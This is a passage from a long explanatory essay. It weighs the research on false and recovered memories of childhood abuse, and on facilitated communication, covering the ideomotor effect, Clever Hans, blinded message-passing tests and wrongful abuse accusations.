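I would put more weight on the 14% than on either of the disputed figures, because it is based on what people said they remembered. But eight of those 17 people had already reported some memory when they first read the story, before any interviewer had pressed them. A few of the eight may have been remembering a real event, while others may have responded to the written story alone. Of the 105 people who reported no memory at first, nine claimed one at the end.

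Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) point out in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* that independent coders also often disagreed on the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Murphy's coders reached 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's fell to 0.49 on at least one measure. Psychologists usually want 0.7 or 0.8. Either team might therefore get a somewhat different rate if new coders applied the same rules.

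A similar argument had followed an experiment by Shaw and Porter (2015), who reported persuading 70% of a group of students that they had committed a crime as teenagers. Wade and other allies of Loftus recoded the transcripts to separate remembering from merely believing, and the figure fell to between 26% and 30%. Sceptics of false memory are therefore not the only ones who have found the published rates too high.

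### From a shopping centre to abuse

Szojka and colleagues accept that experimenters can plant false memories, but doubt that the results generalize well to allegations of sexual abuse. In the experiments, a trusted relative appears to vouch for an ordinary event, the researchers supply a complete story, and nothing is at stake. A child who has not been abused is much less familiar with the idea of abuse than with ordinary events. Pezdek and Hodge (1999) tried to plant false memories of two events in children, getting lost in a mall and receiving an enema. Most of the children remembered neither, but those who accepted a false event were far more likely to accept getting lost than the enema. Abused children are also often reluctant to disclose the abuse, and investigators and courts examine what they do say.

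These are good reasons not to use the mall experiments to dismiss a child's report of abuse. They apply less well to an adult in recovered memory therapy. Her therapist might spend months making abuse seem plausible, with symptom lists, books and stories about other patients. She did not have to invent the idea of abuse, and she often came to the therapist already looking for the cause of her distress. *False memories in forensic psychology* (2024) adds that the experiments take about three interviews, whereas a therapist looking for repressed memories may spend a great many sessions on them.

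Some evidence suggests that false memories of frightening events can be planted too. Porter and colleagues (1999) suggested to 77 students that they had been through something like a serious animal attack or accident as children. When students remembered nothing, the interviewers applied social pressure and taught them guided imagery. By the third interview, the researchers judged that 26% had a complete false memory and another 30% had a partial one. However, an animal attack differs from incest, and remembering one does not require a student to think worse of a parent.

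The experiments estimate how often people remember a suggested event that did not happen. The proportion of memories recovered in therapy that are false also depends on how many clients had really been abused, and how many of those recovered a true memory. It therefore cannot be calculated from the experimental rate alone, even if everyone agreed on that rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that therapists use suggestive methods on 1,000 clients who remember no abuse. Of these, 100 were in fact abused, and half of them recover a true memory, which makes 50 true memories. If 4% of the other 900 form a false memory, 36 of the 86 recovered memories are false, or about 42%. If 35% do, 315 of 365 are false, or about 86%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why a low rate still matters, as Wade and colleagues say. When therapists search for abuse in many people who never suffered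 it, a large share of the recovered memories can be false even if the method seldom misleads any one person.

### Looking for outside evidence

Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues (2007), in *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, used advertisements in local newspapers to find 128 people who said they had experienced abusive sexual contact at or before the age of twelve. Of these, 71 had always remembered the abuse, and the other 57 believed they had once been completely unaware of it. The memory had come back outside therapy for 41 of them and during therapy for 16.

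The researchers asked all participants who else could support their account. Two raters then interviewed those people without knowing which kind of memory each participant had. Without this blinding, a rater who distrusted therapy might have demanded stronger evidence for memories recovered there. The raters considered a memory corroborated if someone else had learned of the abuse within about a week after it happened, reported abuse by the same person, or admitted to committing it.

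The raters found corroboration for 45% of the people who had always remembered and for 37% of those whose memories had returned outside therapy. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. They found no corroboration for the 16 people who had recovered their memories in therapy.

With only sixteen people, chance could have affected the result. If the real corroboration rate in that group had been 37%, as it was outside therapy, the probability of corroborating none of the sixteen would have been less than one in a thousand. Memories recovered in therapy were therefore probably harder to corroborate. But if the real rate had been 10%, there would have been almost a one in five chance of corroborating none, so some of these people, or others like them, may have had memories that someone could have confirmed.

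An uncorroborated memory can still be true. The raters could not corroborate 55% of the continuous memories either, and few people would conclude that all of those were false. Most abuse happens in private, and many victims tell no one. If victims who had kept silent were also more likely to end up in therapy, memories recovered there would be harder to corroborate even if they were all true. Geraerts and colleagues looked for signs of this, but the participants who had recovered memories in therapy had talked about the abuse about as often as the others. The two groups with recovered memories also did not differ significantly in the reported severity of the abuse, the age at which it happened or the relationship to the abuser. But one of the groups had only sixteen people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

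Corroboration does not prove that a memory is true either. The most common kind was another person reporting abuse by the same perpetrator, and that person could have been influenced by hearing the first accusation. Geraerts and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that people who had always remembered and people who had recovered memories outside therapy relied on this kind of support to a similar extent. It therefore probably does not explain why the two groups had such similar rates of corroboration.

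People whose memories came back outside therapy had been much more surprised to discover them than people who recovered memories in therapy, and the more surprised people were, the more likely the raters were to find corroboration. This fits the idea that expectation contributed to the memories recovered in therapy, since a client who has spent months looking for a memory of abuse would not be very surprised to find one. But some people may have sought therapy because they already suspected abuse, so the expectation need not have come from the therapist. Geraerts and colleagues also grouped people by whether the memory returned in therapy, not by what the therapist had done, so the result cannot show which methods were to blame.

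A second study, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying recovered memory experiences of childhood sexual abuse* (Geraerts, Lindsay and colleagues, 2009), found that the two groups made different kinds of memory mistakes. People who had recovered memories through suggestive therapy were unusually prone to false memories in laboratory tests. In a common test of this kind, people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" and later claim to have seen "sleep", which was not on the list. People whose memories had returned spontaneously did not show this tendency, but they were unusually prone to forgetting that they had remembered something before.

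Ordinary forgetting may therefore explain some recovered memories. A woman might think about her abuse at twenty, forget having done so, and at thirty-five be shocked by a memory that seems to come from nowhere. The abuse would be real, and she would be mistaken only about how long she had gone without remembering it. The study does not show which explanation is right for any one person, since someone who easily forms false memories can also have been abused. It also does not show whether suggestive therapy made people more prone to false memories or attracted people who already were.

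### Can people forget abuse?

Many clinicians instead prefer to explain delayed memories through dissociative amnesia. This psychiatric diagnosis is for people who cannot recall important information about their own lives, usually something traumatic, when ordinary forgetting does not seem to account for it. Its defenders say that a child may detach from an overwhelming experience while it is happening and later be unable to recall it at will until a reminder brings it back.

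The best evidence that people can forget abuse for years comes from cases recorded at the time. For *Recall of Childhood Trauma* (1994), Linda Williams interviewed 129 women about seventeen years after they had been reported as victims of childhood sexual abuse. The interviews covered their histories in detail, but 38% of the women did not mention the recorded abuse. No therapist had suggested the abuse to them. The claim that nobody could forget such a thing is therefore a poor argument against a delayed memory.

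Critics reply that a woman who does not mention abuse to an interviewer may remember it but prefer not to discuss it. Some of the women had been so young that they would have forgotten almost anything from that age. Others may not have understood the event as abuse, or may have thought about it so rarely that it faded like other memories. In *The Return of the Repressed* (2019), Otgaar and colleagues argue that dissociative amnesia is a new name for repression and is equally unsupported. Drouin and colleagues report that most memory experts doubt that people often repress traumatic memories.

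On this evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about mechanism. Williams's interviews show that many people do not report documented abuse, but not that a special process blocked the memory. Ordinary forgetting, reluctance to talk about the abuse, and forgetting that one had remembered it before could together explain many cases, though it is hard to prove that they explain every one.

Recovered memory therapy would not have been justified even if its defenders were right. If we take Williams's figure at face value, 38% of abused people have no memory of their abuse. Almost everyone who was not abused also has no memory of abuse. A lack of memories is then about 0.38 times as likely in someone who was abused as in someone who was not, so it should lower the odds of abuse, yet many therapists treated it as a reason to keep searching for memories. A therapist who first put the chance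 that a client had been abused at 20% should lower it to about 9% on learning that she remembers no abuse.

Research has discredited the techniques therapists used to search for memories of abuse. Hypnosis, guided imagery and months of encouragement can produce images of abuse whether or not the person was abused, so an image that emerges this way is weak evidence, however vivid it becomes. But the research gives no reason to reject a memory merely because it came late. Geraerts and colleagues could corroborate memories that had returned outside therapy nearly as often as memories people had never lost.

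## How could facilitators write messages without knowing it?

Hundreds of facilitators reported a strong impression that the disabled person was the author of the FC messages. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, think it unlikely that so many people were lying. But it seems odd that a facilitator could write a message and take it for someone else's, because, unlike a false memory, the message forms letter by letter in front of her.

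### One letter at a time

In a typical session, the facilitator sits with the disabled person at a keyboard or letter board and holds his hand so that the index finger points. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an article on a website critical of FC, repeats Genae Hall's (1993) list of the facilitator's other jobs. The facilitator positions the person's arm, presses back against it as he selects each letter, pulls his hand away afterwards, keeps up a rhythm and pulls back from obvious errors. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which is sympathetic to FC, adds that the facilitator may instead support his wrist, elbow, shoulder or back, and that the original aim was to withdraw this support as he improved.

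Facilitators learned that they must not influence the message. But their job included pulling the other person's hand back from an "obvious error", which a facilitator can only do if she already has some idea of which letter should come next. Correcting errors therefore required her to influence the message.

Researchers also noticed that facilitators looked at the letters while the disabled person often looked elsewhere. Someone pointing with one finger has to look to find the letters, unlike a trained typist, who can look away because her fingers rest on familiar keys.

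Some facilitators told researchers that they also helped knowingly, by typing the first letters of a word to get the person started or by finishing a word once they had the gist. A facilitator who saw "I AM HUN" on the screen shortly before lunch could easily guess the rest without the other person's input.

Emiko Kezuka (1997) measured the force between the facilitator's hand and the typist's. She studied J, an autistic girl who had typed with her mother's support for more than six years. According to *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, J's output included poetry, essays and a foreign language. J could press keys by herself but had never produced a message alone.

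Kezuka had the mother and J play a game in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. In some trials they were connected only by a rod attached to J's finger, and instruments recorded the force on it. When the mother could see the card, J's answers were correct. The recordings showed the mother holding J's finger back when it began to leave the right key, and drawing it back when it overshot. Slowed-down video showed J making several quick movements above the keyboard before pressing a key, apparently waiting for a slight change in pressure.

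J was taking part, but her skill was in following her mother's hand. Kezuka produced a similar effect with adults and children who had no disability, some of whom said their hands felt heavy when they moved past the correct answer. J and her mother were only one pair, and their method resembled FC but wasn't called that. Their case shows how a facilitator can steer a hand, but it doesn't measure how often facilitators did.

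### Movements people do not know they make

The physiologist William Carpenter named this kind of movement the ideomotor effect in 1852. A person's own expectations cause small movements that the person has no sense of making. For example, if you hold a weight on a string and expect it to swing, it may well start to. *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* notes that this happens even to people told to keep the weight still.

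In the 1850s the fashionable example was table-turning, in which people rested their hands on a table and waited for it to move. They attributed its movement to electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. The physicist Michael Faraday suspected that their hands were moving it, and *Faraday to the Editor of the Times* (1853) describes how he tested this. He put a sliding piece of cardboard under the turners' hands and connected it to a long, light lever that worked as a pointer. The pointer would go one way if the table moved first and carried the hands along, and the other way if the hands moved first.

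Faraday then varied whether the turners could see the pointer. When he hid it, it wavered, showing that their hands were pushing in the direction they wanted the table to go, although they honestly believed they were pressing straight down. Once they could see from the pointer that they were pushing sideways, they stopped. The pointer then stayed steady and the table no longer turned, however long they persevered.

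A facilitator had no such pointer. The only thing she could see moving was the other person's finger, which was supposed to move.

The Ouija board works in much the same way, with a pointer that slides from letter to letter under the players' fingertips. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* explains that the pointer amplifies tiny movements, and that players who don't feel themselves making these movements often credit a spirit. The spelling can be no better than the players' own, which is presumably why the messages from James Mulick's childhood board contained his spelling mistakes.

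### Clever Hans

Unlike table-turners, who touched the table they moved, the Berlin horse owner Wilhelm von Osten did not touch his horse, Clever Hans. By 1904 Hans could apparently read, do sums and name musical notes, tapping his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when the horse had to tap a number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present had seen it. In another test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 when they repeated the sums knowing the answers.

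Hans therefore depended on the questioner, and Pfungst next varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the signal. Von Osten bent slightly forward after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked his head up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst could then control the horse at will, and even stooping to write a note would start Hans tapping.

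Von Osten thought Hans could hear him silently speaking the question. To demonstrate this, he closed his nose and mouth or otherwise blocked the supposed sound, and Hans got 95% of the answers wrong. In 28 trials in which the sound could supposedly get through, Hans made no mistakes. But when Pfungst tried the same thing, Hans did just as well without any silent question. Von Osten's demonstrations looked like careful experiments, but he knew what each one was supposed to show and had apparently been cueing the horse to fail whenever his theory predicted failure.

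Pfungst then took the horse's place. Standing beside each of 25 people as they thought of a number, he tapped with his hand and stopped when he thought he saw a signal. All but two made the same kind of movement when he reached the right number, although it was seldom more than a millimetre. Very few had noticed themselves moving.

In another experiment, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", choosing each time from four or six possibilities. Pfungst guessed the words from their head and eye movements and was right 73% of the time, compared with at most 25% by chance. He told some people what the signal was, and they still found it very hard to suppress. Seeing a cue as it happens, as Faraday's table-turners did, may therefore be more useful than knowing about it in general.

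### Crediting the answers to someone else

These demonstrations explain the movements, but not why facilitators believed that whole sentences came from someone else. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998), Burgess, Kirsch, Shane and colleagues tried to produce that belief in the laboratory. They taught FC to forty college students with a commercial training video, then asked them to facilitate for a woman they described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. She was in fact working with the researchers.

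The students' only training was one video. They were then given information, most of which the woman did not know, so that the researchers could tell whose answers these were. The responses of 89% of the students matched what they had been told. Yet all forty credited the woman with at least some of the communication, and most credited her with all of it.

Wegner and colleagues first tested whether people can keep their knowledge out of their answers when they try. They told 64 Harvard students to answer yes-or-no questions as randomly as possible. Random answers would have been right about half the time. On easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, the students were right 82% of the time, compared with 54% on questions too obscure for most people to know.

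Some of those students may not have tried very hard. In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues offered one group a $50 prize for the most random answers. The prize made no difference to how often people were right, but it made them more confident that they had answered randomly. Those competing for it estimated that they had been right 52% of the time, about what chance would give, when the true figure was 64%.

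The other question was why people credit their own answers to someone else. In one experiment, nineteen students at the University of Virginia each put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no". A partner, who was working with the researchers, rested two fingers on top of the student's, and the student had to sense which key the partner wanted to press. Both wore headphones, but only the student heard questions.

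The students got 87% of the easy questions right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students who felt nothing were told to guess, and they could sensibly guess that their partner knew how many sides a triangle has. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the students' estimates afterwards of how much the partner had influenced the answers. The average estimate was 36%, though the partner had no influence. None of the students chose zero, and six of the nineteen gave the partner more than half.

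Two further experiments looked for what increased this credit:

| What the researchers varied | Average credit given to the partner |
|---|---|
| Students first saw a film presenting FC as effective | 41% |
| Students first saw a film debunking it | 24% |
| The partner's fingers rested on the student's | 43% |
| The partner sat nearby without touching | 32% |

The films had a clear effect, but the effect of touch was less certain, since a difference that large would turn up by chance about six times in a hundred. Neither the films nor touch changed how often the students answered the easy questions correctly. Belief in FC seems to have influenced whom people credited with the answers, but not the answers themselves. This may be why information about the controversy over FC didn't change how Burgess's students responded.

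Students who had seen the favourable film were also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they answered, although the partner had not heard the question and so could not have been signalling an answer. The speech therapist Julie Hunt lost her doubts about FC because of the same kind of sensation, when she felt her students pressing towards the letters.

Most of Wegner's students still thought they had supplied more of the answers than their partner, so the experiment did not reproduce a committed facilitator's conviction that the messages come from the partner. Unlike facilitators, the students never saw their answers form words, and they worked with a stranger for only one short session.

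### Why good intentions did not help

Burgess and colleagues concluded that FC was a form of automatic writing, partly because their students' responses correlated with how readily the students moved a pendulum without meaning to. Wegner and colleagues doubted that such unintended movements, known as the ideomotor effect, could fully explain FC, since they are usually small and brief while FC messages could run to pages. They suggested that facilitators chose letters much as people do in ordinary deliberate typing, and lost track only of who was choosing them.

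The two accounts are more similar than they sound. A long message is a series of single letters, each of which needs only a slight push or a moment's resistance. The letters already on the screen narrow down the next one, so the facilitator needs only a feeling about each letter and doesn't have to plan a sentence.

This also explains how a message could surprise the person who wrote it. We usually recognise our own sentences because we meant to say them. Hall suggested that facilitators were too busy with the other person's arm and the rhythm of typing to notice and edit what they were producing. The message could then seem strange or out of character to them, so they attributed it to the disabled person and might sincerely protest that they would never have written it.

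A facilitator's own knowledge and hopes could supply the content of the messages. She usually knew what the person had been doing that week and had ideas about what he might want to say. McGill University's history of FC also mentions facilitators' wish to rescue someone. A facilitator who was sure that a silent child was clever would unknowingly guide his finger to spell clever sentences, and reading them would make her more certain. She amplified her own belief in this way before misleading the parents.

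Facilitators were trained to be sensitive to the person's movements and not to add their own, but the random-answer experiments suggest that people can't keep their knowledge out of the answers just by intending to. They were also taught that FC worked, and in Wegner's experiment that belief made people give more credit for the answers to a partner who was doing nothing. Practice may have made matters worse, since Kezuka thought that people like J gradually learned to respond to fainter cues. A facilitator could then push less each year and reasonably conclude that her partner was becoming independent.

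There is evidence that the disabled person still had some effect on the text. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* compared writing styles and found traces of both the user and the facilitator in FC texts. But the comparison cannot show who supplied the content of any sentence, and a facilitator might write differently when she believes she is typing for a particular person.

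### Holding the board instead of the hand

In assisted spelling, which includes the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the facilitator usually holds up a letter board and the disabled person points to letters without anyone holding his hand. This removes the most obvious way of steering him, but the facilitator can still steer him by moving the board. If she is thinking of the letter A, she may tilt or shift the board so that A is easier to reach, while feeling that she is only keeping it steady.

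A facilitator can also give cues with her body and voice. Critics of FC have described facilitators leaning, nodding, making hand signals and changing the tone or speed of their speech as the partner's finger nears a letter. Kezuka, who had measured the force in J's case, thought experienced facilitators could control a partner "without direct physical contact using subtle visual or auditory signals".

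Clever Hans is the best evidence that this can work. The horse responded accurately to von Osten's head movements from three and a half metres away, much further than anyone sits from a letter board. People can also pick up new cues without noticing. In one of Pfungst's experiments, a man's eyes at first moved left or right when he thought "left" or "right". Pfungst raised his arm whenever he guessed that the man was thinking "left" and lowered it for "right". After seven trials, the man's eyes were moving up and down instead, without his knowing it. A facilitator and a speller who practise together for months have far more opportunity to develop signals.

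This doesn't prove that any particular speller depends on cues. A speller may look at the facilitator for encouragement, and someone who really can spell might spell correctly while the board wobbles. But a facilitator's impression that she is only holding the board doesn't rule out cueing, since von Osten was just as sure that he was only asking his horse questions.

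## How did blinded tests reveal who was writing?

Researchers show a disabled person a picture of a key and the facilitator a picture of a cup, then ask the pair to type the name of the picture. If they type "key", the disabled person supplied the word, and if they type "cup", the facilitator did, even if she doesn't realize it. Researchers call this a message-passing test because it asks for information that the disabled person has and the facilitator lacks.

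If the facilitator and the person being facilitated both see the key, either could have written the word "key". Much everyday FC was like this, because the facilitator had heard the question and often knew the answer.

Testers can also show the facilitator no picture. A typed "key" would then be good evidence for FC, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the disabled person might be nervous or unable to spell the word. Showing the facilitator a different picture removes most of this doubt. If the facilitator sees a cup and the typed answer is "cup", nerves would not explain it, because the disabled person saw only the key.

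Suppose the facilitator sees a picture of a cup and the disabled person sees a different picture. Suppose also that "cup" would be typed in half of such trials if the facilitator were writing, but by accident in only one in a hundred if the disabled person were. A typed "cup" is then fifty times as likely if the facilitator is writing. If the odds that she is writing were even before the trial, they are now 50 to 1, and a second "cup" would raise them to 2,500 to 1 if the two trials were independent.

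### The O.D. Heck study

One of the first such experiments in the United States took place at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York. Staff became interested in FC in 1991, and 25 autistic people there were soon using it. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues wanted objective proof that the messages were real. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on an FC critics' website, quotes them as starting "with every expectation" of finding it.

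The researchers chose the twelve most competent FC users in the programme. Nine of the twelve regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine facilitators, five professionals and four care workers, firmly believed in the method. The researchers let the participants get used to the room, picked pictures of everyday objects and stopped for breaks when someone seemed restless. They also told the participants that the main purpose was to show others that FC was real. All twelve typed that they agreed to take part, and the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

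A screen hid each participant's picture from the facilitator. In one condition, the facilitator supported the typing but saw no picture. In another, the participant typed without physical support. In the third, both saw pictures, which were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

Judges unfamiliar with FC scored 180 trials and found no clear correct answer to the participant's picture. This count presumably leaves out trials with matching pictures, because *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) says the pairs succeeded when the participant and facilitator saw the same picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture, according to the original abstract in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. The other answers were unintelligible or were real words unrelated to the participant's picture.

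Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were controlling the typing without knowing it. The experiment does not show whether the participants recognised the pictures. The participants could not type the names without support either, but a person may know what a key is and be unable to spell the word.

The result devastated the facilitators, but *Interviews with former facilitators*, on the same critics' website, credits them with speaking out against FC in the documentary *Prisoners of Silence*.

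### Every FC user in two schools

Defenders of FC could still argue that Wheeler's twelve participants were unrepresentative, so Saloviita and colleagues tested every pupil who regularly used FC in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The eleven pupils, aged 7 to 15, attended two schools and had used FC for one to three years. Staff judged from their typing that six of them had normal or even superior intelligence.

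The researchers tried hard to make the testing feel ordinary. The schools' own speech therapist, who already knew the children, ran the tests, and nearly all the sessions took place in the therapy room. The schools chose the facilitators they thought most successful. The therapist held papers out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes, instead of putting up a screen. A facilitator could have peeked, but that would have made FC look better.

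| Task | Correct when the facilitator knew the answer | Correct when the facilitator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 88% | 2% |
| Reading a word and typing it | 64% | 3% |
| Naming a picture | not tried | 0% |
| Describing a picture | not tried | 0% |

In total, the pairs gave 81 correct answers in 100 trials when the facilitator knew the answer, and 3 in 190 when the facilitator did not. The three successes are doubtful. One was "pocket knife", which the facilitator had seen in an earlier test, and the pair had just typed the same answer, wrongly, for a ball. The other two were the common words "boy" and "watch", and both came with other words that did not fit. The two pupils involved could not pick out any letters when the therapist later asked them to.

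The wrong answers are more informative. In the reading task, when the facilitator and the pupil saw different words, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers. In another task, the pupil saw a rabbit asleep in a cage while the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". Four answers included "sleeps", among them "girl sleeps at home", and none mentioned a rabbit. The facilitators seem to have filled in a scene around the one word they had.

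The therapist also asked the pupils to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. This time the facilitators knew the answer but could not see the letters, and none of the pupils managed it. When the therapist quietly turned the paper keyboard face down, two pupils turned it back over and the other seven kept tapping the blank side.

Two of the eleven could write single words without help, and FC made their writing worse. One girl, shown a teddy bear eating honey, typed "ollo illoillo oppi" with a facilitator. On her own, she wrote that the teddy was eating honey, leaving out only a space.

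### The rest of the evidence

*Controlled Studies*, a list on the critics' website, summarises about forty studies published or presented between 1992 and 2014. Not all were message-passing tests, and the critics chose what to include. Still, the list mentions possible successes for only seven people, in three studies, and either calls those successes questionable or notes that the researchers had not ruled out other explanations.

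In one of the larger studies, Szempruch and Jacobson (1993) tested 23 people, and none of them identified a single object. In another, Eberlin and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after twenty hours of FC training, to give any hidden literacy time to appear. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the training, but no participant showed them when the facilitator could not see or hear the questions.

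The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, a professional body for people who work with communication aids, commissioned a review of the research. In that review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), Ralf Schlosser and colleagues drew their conclusion only from experiments that could show who was writing. They found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues looked for later papers and found three interview studies and fifteen commentaries, none of which had tested authorship.

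Schlosser and Hemsley worked on both reviews, so the two are not fully independent. But anyone who doubts their conclusions can challenge them by producing one experiment the reviews overlooked. The 2018 review also adds less than its title may suggest, because it found no new tests, favourable or not.

### Janyce Boynton

In 1992, a facilitator in Maine named Janyce Boynton supported the hand of Betsy Wheaton, a sixteen-year-old who did not speak, as they typed messages accusing Betsy's parents of sexual abuse. According to McGill University, the case is a well-known example of a recurring pattern in which authorities take a child away and investigators eventually find the parents innocent.

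Boynton gave her account in *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016), published in The Daily Orange, Syracuse University's student newspaper. Her training lasted two days and was mostly lectures, and she practised only on other trainees, never on a non-speaking person. The trainers told her that FC users were trusting their facilitators to help them speak out. She came to feel that she was the only person Betsy trusted. She also knew that disabled children are abused more often than other children, "so it's already on your mind," she said.

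When an accusation appeared on the keyboard, the facilitator was frightened, as anyone would be by such news from a child. "It's a circle," she told the newspaper. Her fear influenced the messages, and reading them made her more afraid.

According to The NESS (2012), a blog by the neurologist Steven Novella, Boynton had followed published guidelines for avoiding self-deception. The guidelines did not help her, because she relied on her own impression of who was moving the hand.

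Boynton then took a double-blind test with Betsy, which showed that Boynton was the author. She was the only facilitator involved in the Wheaton case to take such a test, as she writes in *Has FC changed since the early 1990s? Part 2*, on the critics' website. She told The Daily Orange it was hard to accept that "you went through all that time talking to yourself". But she accepted it, gave up FC, and later became one of its best-known critics.

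The test removed the main reason to suspect the Wheatons. No test of authorship could prove that nobody had ever abused Betsy, but since the accusation was Boynton's, it should not have made anyone more suspicious of her parents. Such a test also protects children who really are being abused, because a child whose messages are written by a facilitator has no more chance of reporting abuse than before, and the facilitator may well accuse the wrong person.

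Other families went through the same thing. *Controlled Studies* lists a case investigated by Calculator and Hatch (1995), in which a father had to leave home for six months after two facilitators typed accusations with his son. The boy's answers were all correct when the facilitators knew the tester's questions, but his ability to answer depended on what they knew. In a case from Bligh and Kupperman (1993), the authorities removed a legally blind child from her home after an FC message accused her mother's fiancé. Testing showed that the facilitator was the source, the court dismissed the charges, and the child went home. The facilitator still believed FC worked and kept using it in her classroom.

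### Were the tests unfair?

Biklen and Crossley, who had done most to spread FC, argued that testing makes people anxious and damages their trust in the facilitator. Crossley warned that aggressive questioning can silence even people who can speak. This is a reasonable worry about a bad test, and several researchers addressed it by changing the test.

Kerrin and colleagues (1998) tested two autistic students during ordinary lessons. According to *Analysis of “Who’s Doing the Pointing”*, another article on the critics' website, the speech therapist who facilitated began wearing sunglasses in class a week beforehand. For the blinded trials, she put a piece of cardboard behind the lenses. The students didn't seem to notice, but their answers were more accurate when she could see. She had never used FC with either student before, so the study is weak evidence about pairs who had worked together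 for years.

Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994) worked with seven students who supposedly communicated through FC far above their expected level. Each student did a school activity and then typed about it with a facilitator. The researchers had given the facilitator either true or false information about the activity. All four facilitators guided the typing to a large degree. One student passed on real information in two trials, according to the abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club.

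The same researchers later retested one of the students for whom FC had seemed to work. He conveyed no information through FC, but when he could hand picture cards to a teacher who did not know the answer, he was right every time. This showed that he could tell people things they didn't know, and that being tested did not make him too anxious to do so.

Anxiety also doesn't explain the pattern of results within an experiment. In Wheeler's study, participants had no obvious way of knowing whether the facilitator had seen the same picture, so they should have been equally nervous either way. But the pairs typed the name of the participant's picture only when the facilitator had seen it too. In the Finnish schools, the children sometimes resisted FC during the tests, but staff said the children also resisted it on ordinary school days.

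Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) raise a more interesting version of the objection in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*. They point out that speaking children get years of practice in telling adults things the adults do not know. Non-speaking children get little practice, and even their FC or letter-board training tends to use material the assistant already knows. These children may do badly on a message-passing test because the task is new to them.

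This might well explain some failures, but not why the answers so often named the picture the facilitator had seen. It also creates a serious problem for anyone who wants to defend FC. Parents valued the messages because they seemed to contain new information about what their child thought, wanted or had suffered. If a non-speaking person cannot yet tell his facilitator what is on a card, it is hard to see why a court should believe that he has told her about a crime.

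Biklen also suggested that FC users have trouble finding a particular word on demand. Saloviita and colleagues allowed for this by accepting near misses, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife, and by letting pupils describe a picture in any words they liked. None of the 35 descriptions was correct. Vazquez (1995) turned the test into a game and repeated it over five months with three autistic people, who never typed the right answer without cues. One of them, shown a banana, typed "little green garbage truck". Someone who couldn't find the word "banana" might type "fruit" or "yellow", but is unlikely to type "garbage truck". The supposed difficulty also hardly appeared when the facilitator knew the answer.

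### The reported successes

A few researchers have reported that FC users passed blinded tests. The best-known reports are by Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) and by Weiss, Wagner and Bauman (1996). Mark Mostert reviewed both in 2001 and discounted them, according to *Systematic Reviews*, a page on the critics' website.

Successes like these matter because one person who could reliably pass on hidden information would refute the claim that FC never works. But a few correct answers are not enough, because facilitators can guess, especially if they know the possible answers. In a test by Cabay (1994), facilitators who knew the pool of items, but not which one the tester had presented, produced 19% correct answers. A real ability should also appear on a retest, but the student who did so well with picture cards had no success with FC the second time.

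Researchers' conclusions about FC have depended heavily on their methods. Saloviita and colleagues found that since 1999 every study with controlled message-passing trials had counted against FC, while every uncontrolled, observational study had favoured it. Emerson, Grayson and Griffiths (2001) found evidence against FC in their controlled trials but thought their clinical experience supported it.

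Many of the favourable studies look for signs that the disabled person wrote the text, such as odd spellings and unusual phrases. Saloviita reviewed nine of these studies in 2018. *Systematic Reviews* quotes him as objecting that the FC texts resembled neither the facilitators' normal writing nor the independent writing of young autistic people. If an unfamiliar style rules out the facilitator as author, it also rules out the disabled person. A simpler explanation is that the style is odd because two people were moving one finger around a keyboard.

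### Eye movements

The eye-tracking study by Jaswal and colleagues is the most serious evidence that supporters have offered in recent years. It concerns assisted spelling, in which nobody holds the participant's hand. Nine autistic people with at least two years' experience of the method wore glasses that recorded where they looked. An assistant who knew them read aloud a short text about the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, then asked them questions and held up a letter board for the answers. When asked about something he had to wait for, one participant spelled "I feel like world is waiting on me".

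Jaswal and colleagues reasoned that cues would make spelling slow and inaccurate. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 possibilities, and the speller would have to notice the signal, work out what it meant and act on it. But the participants pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second before. They paused longer between words than within them. They were quicker with common letter pairs such as "nt" than with rare ones such as "tn", as practised typists are.

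These results make it unlikely that the participants were holding out a finger while the assistant moved the board under it. They were looking for letters and choosing where to point. But someone who follows a cue also looks at the letter before pointing to it. The pauses between words are no better evidence, because the assistant could spell too. If she was thinking of each word as she cued it, her hesitations would show up in the speller's timing.

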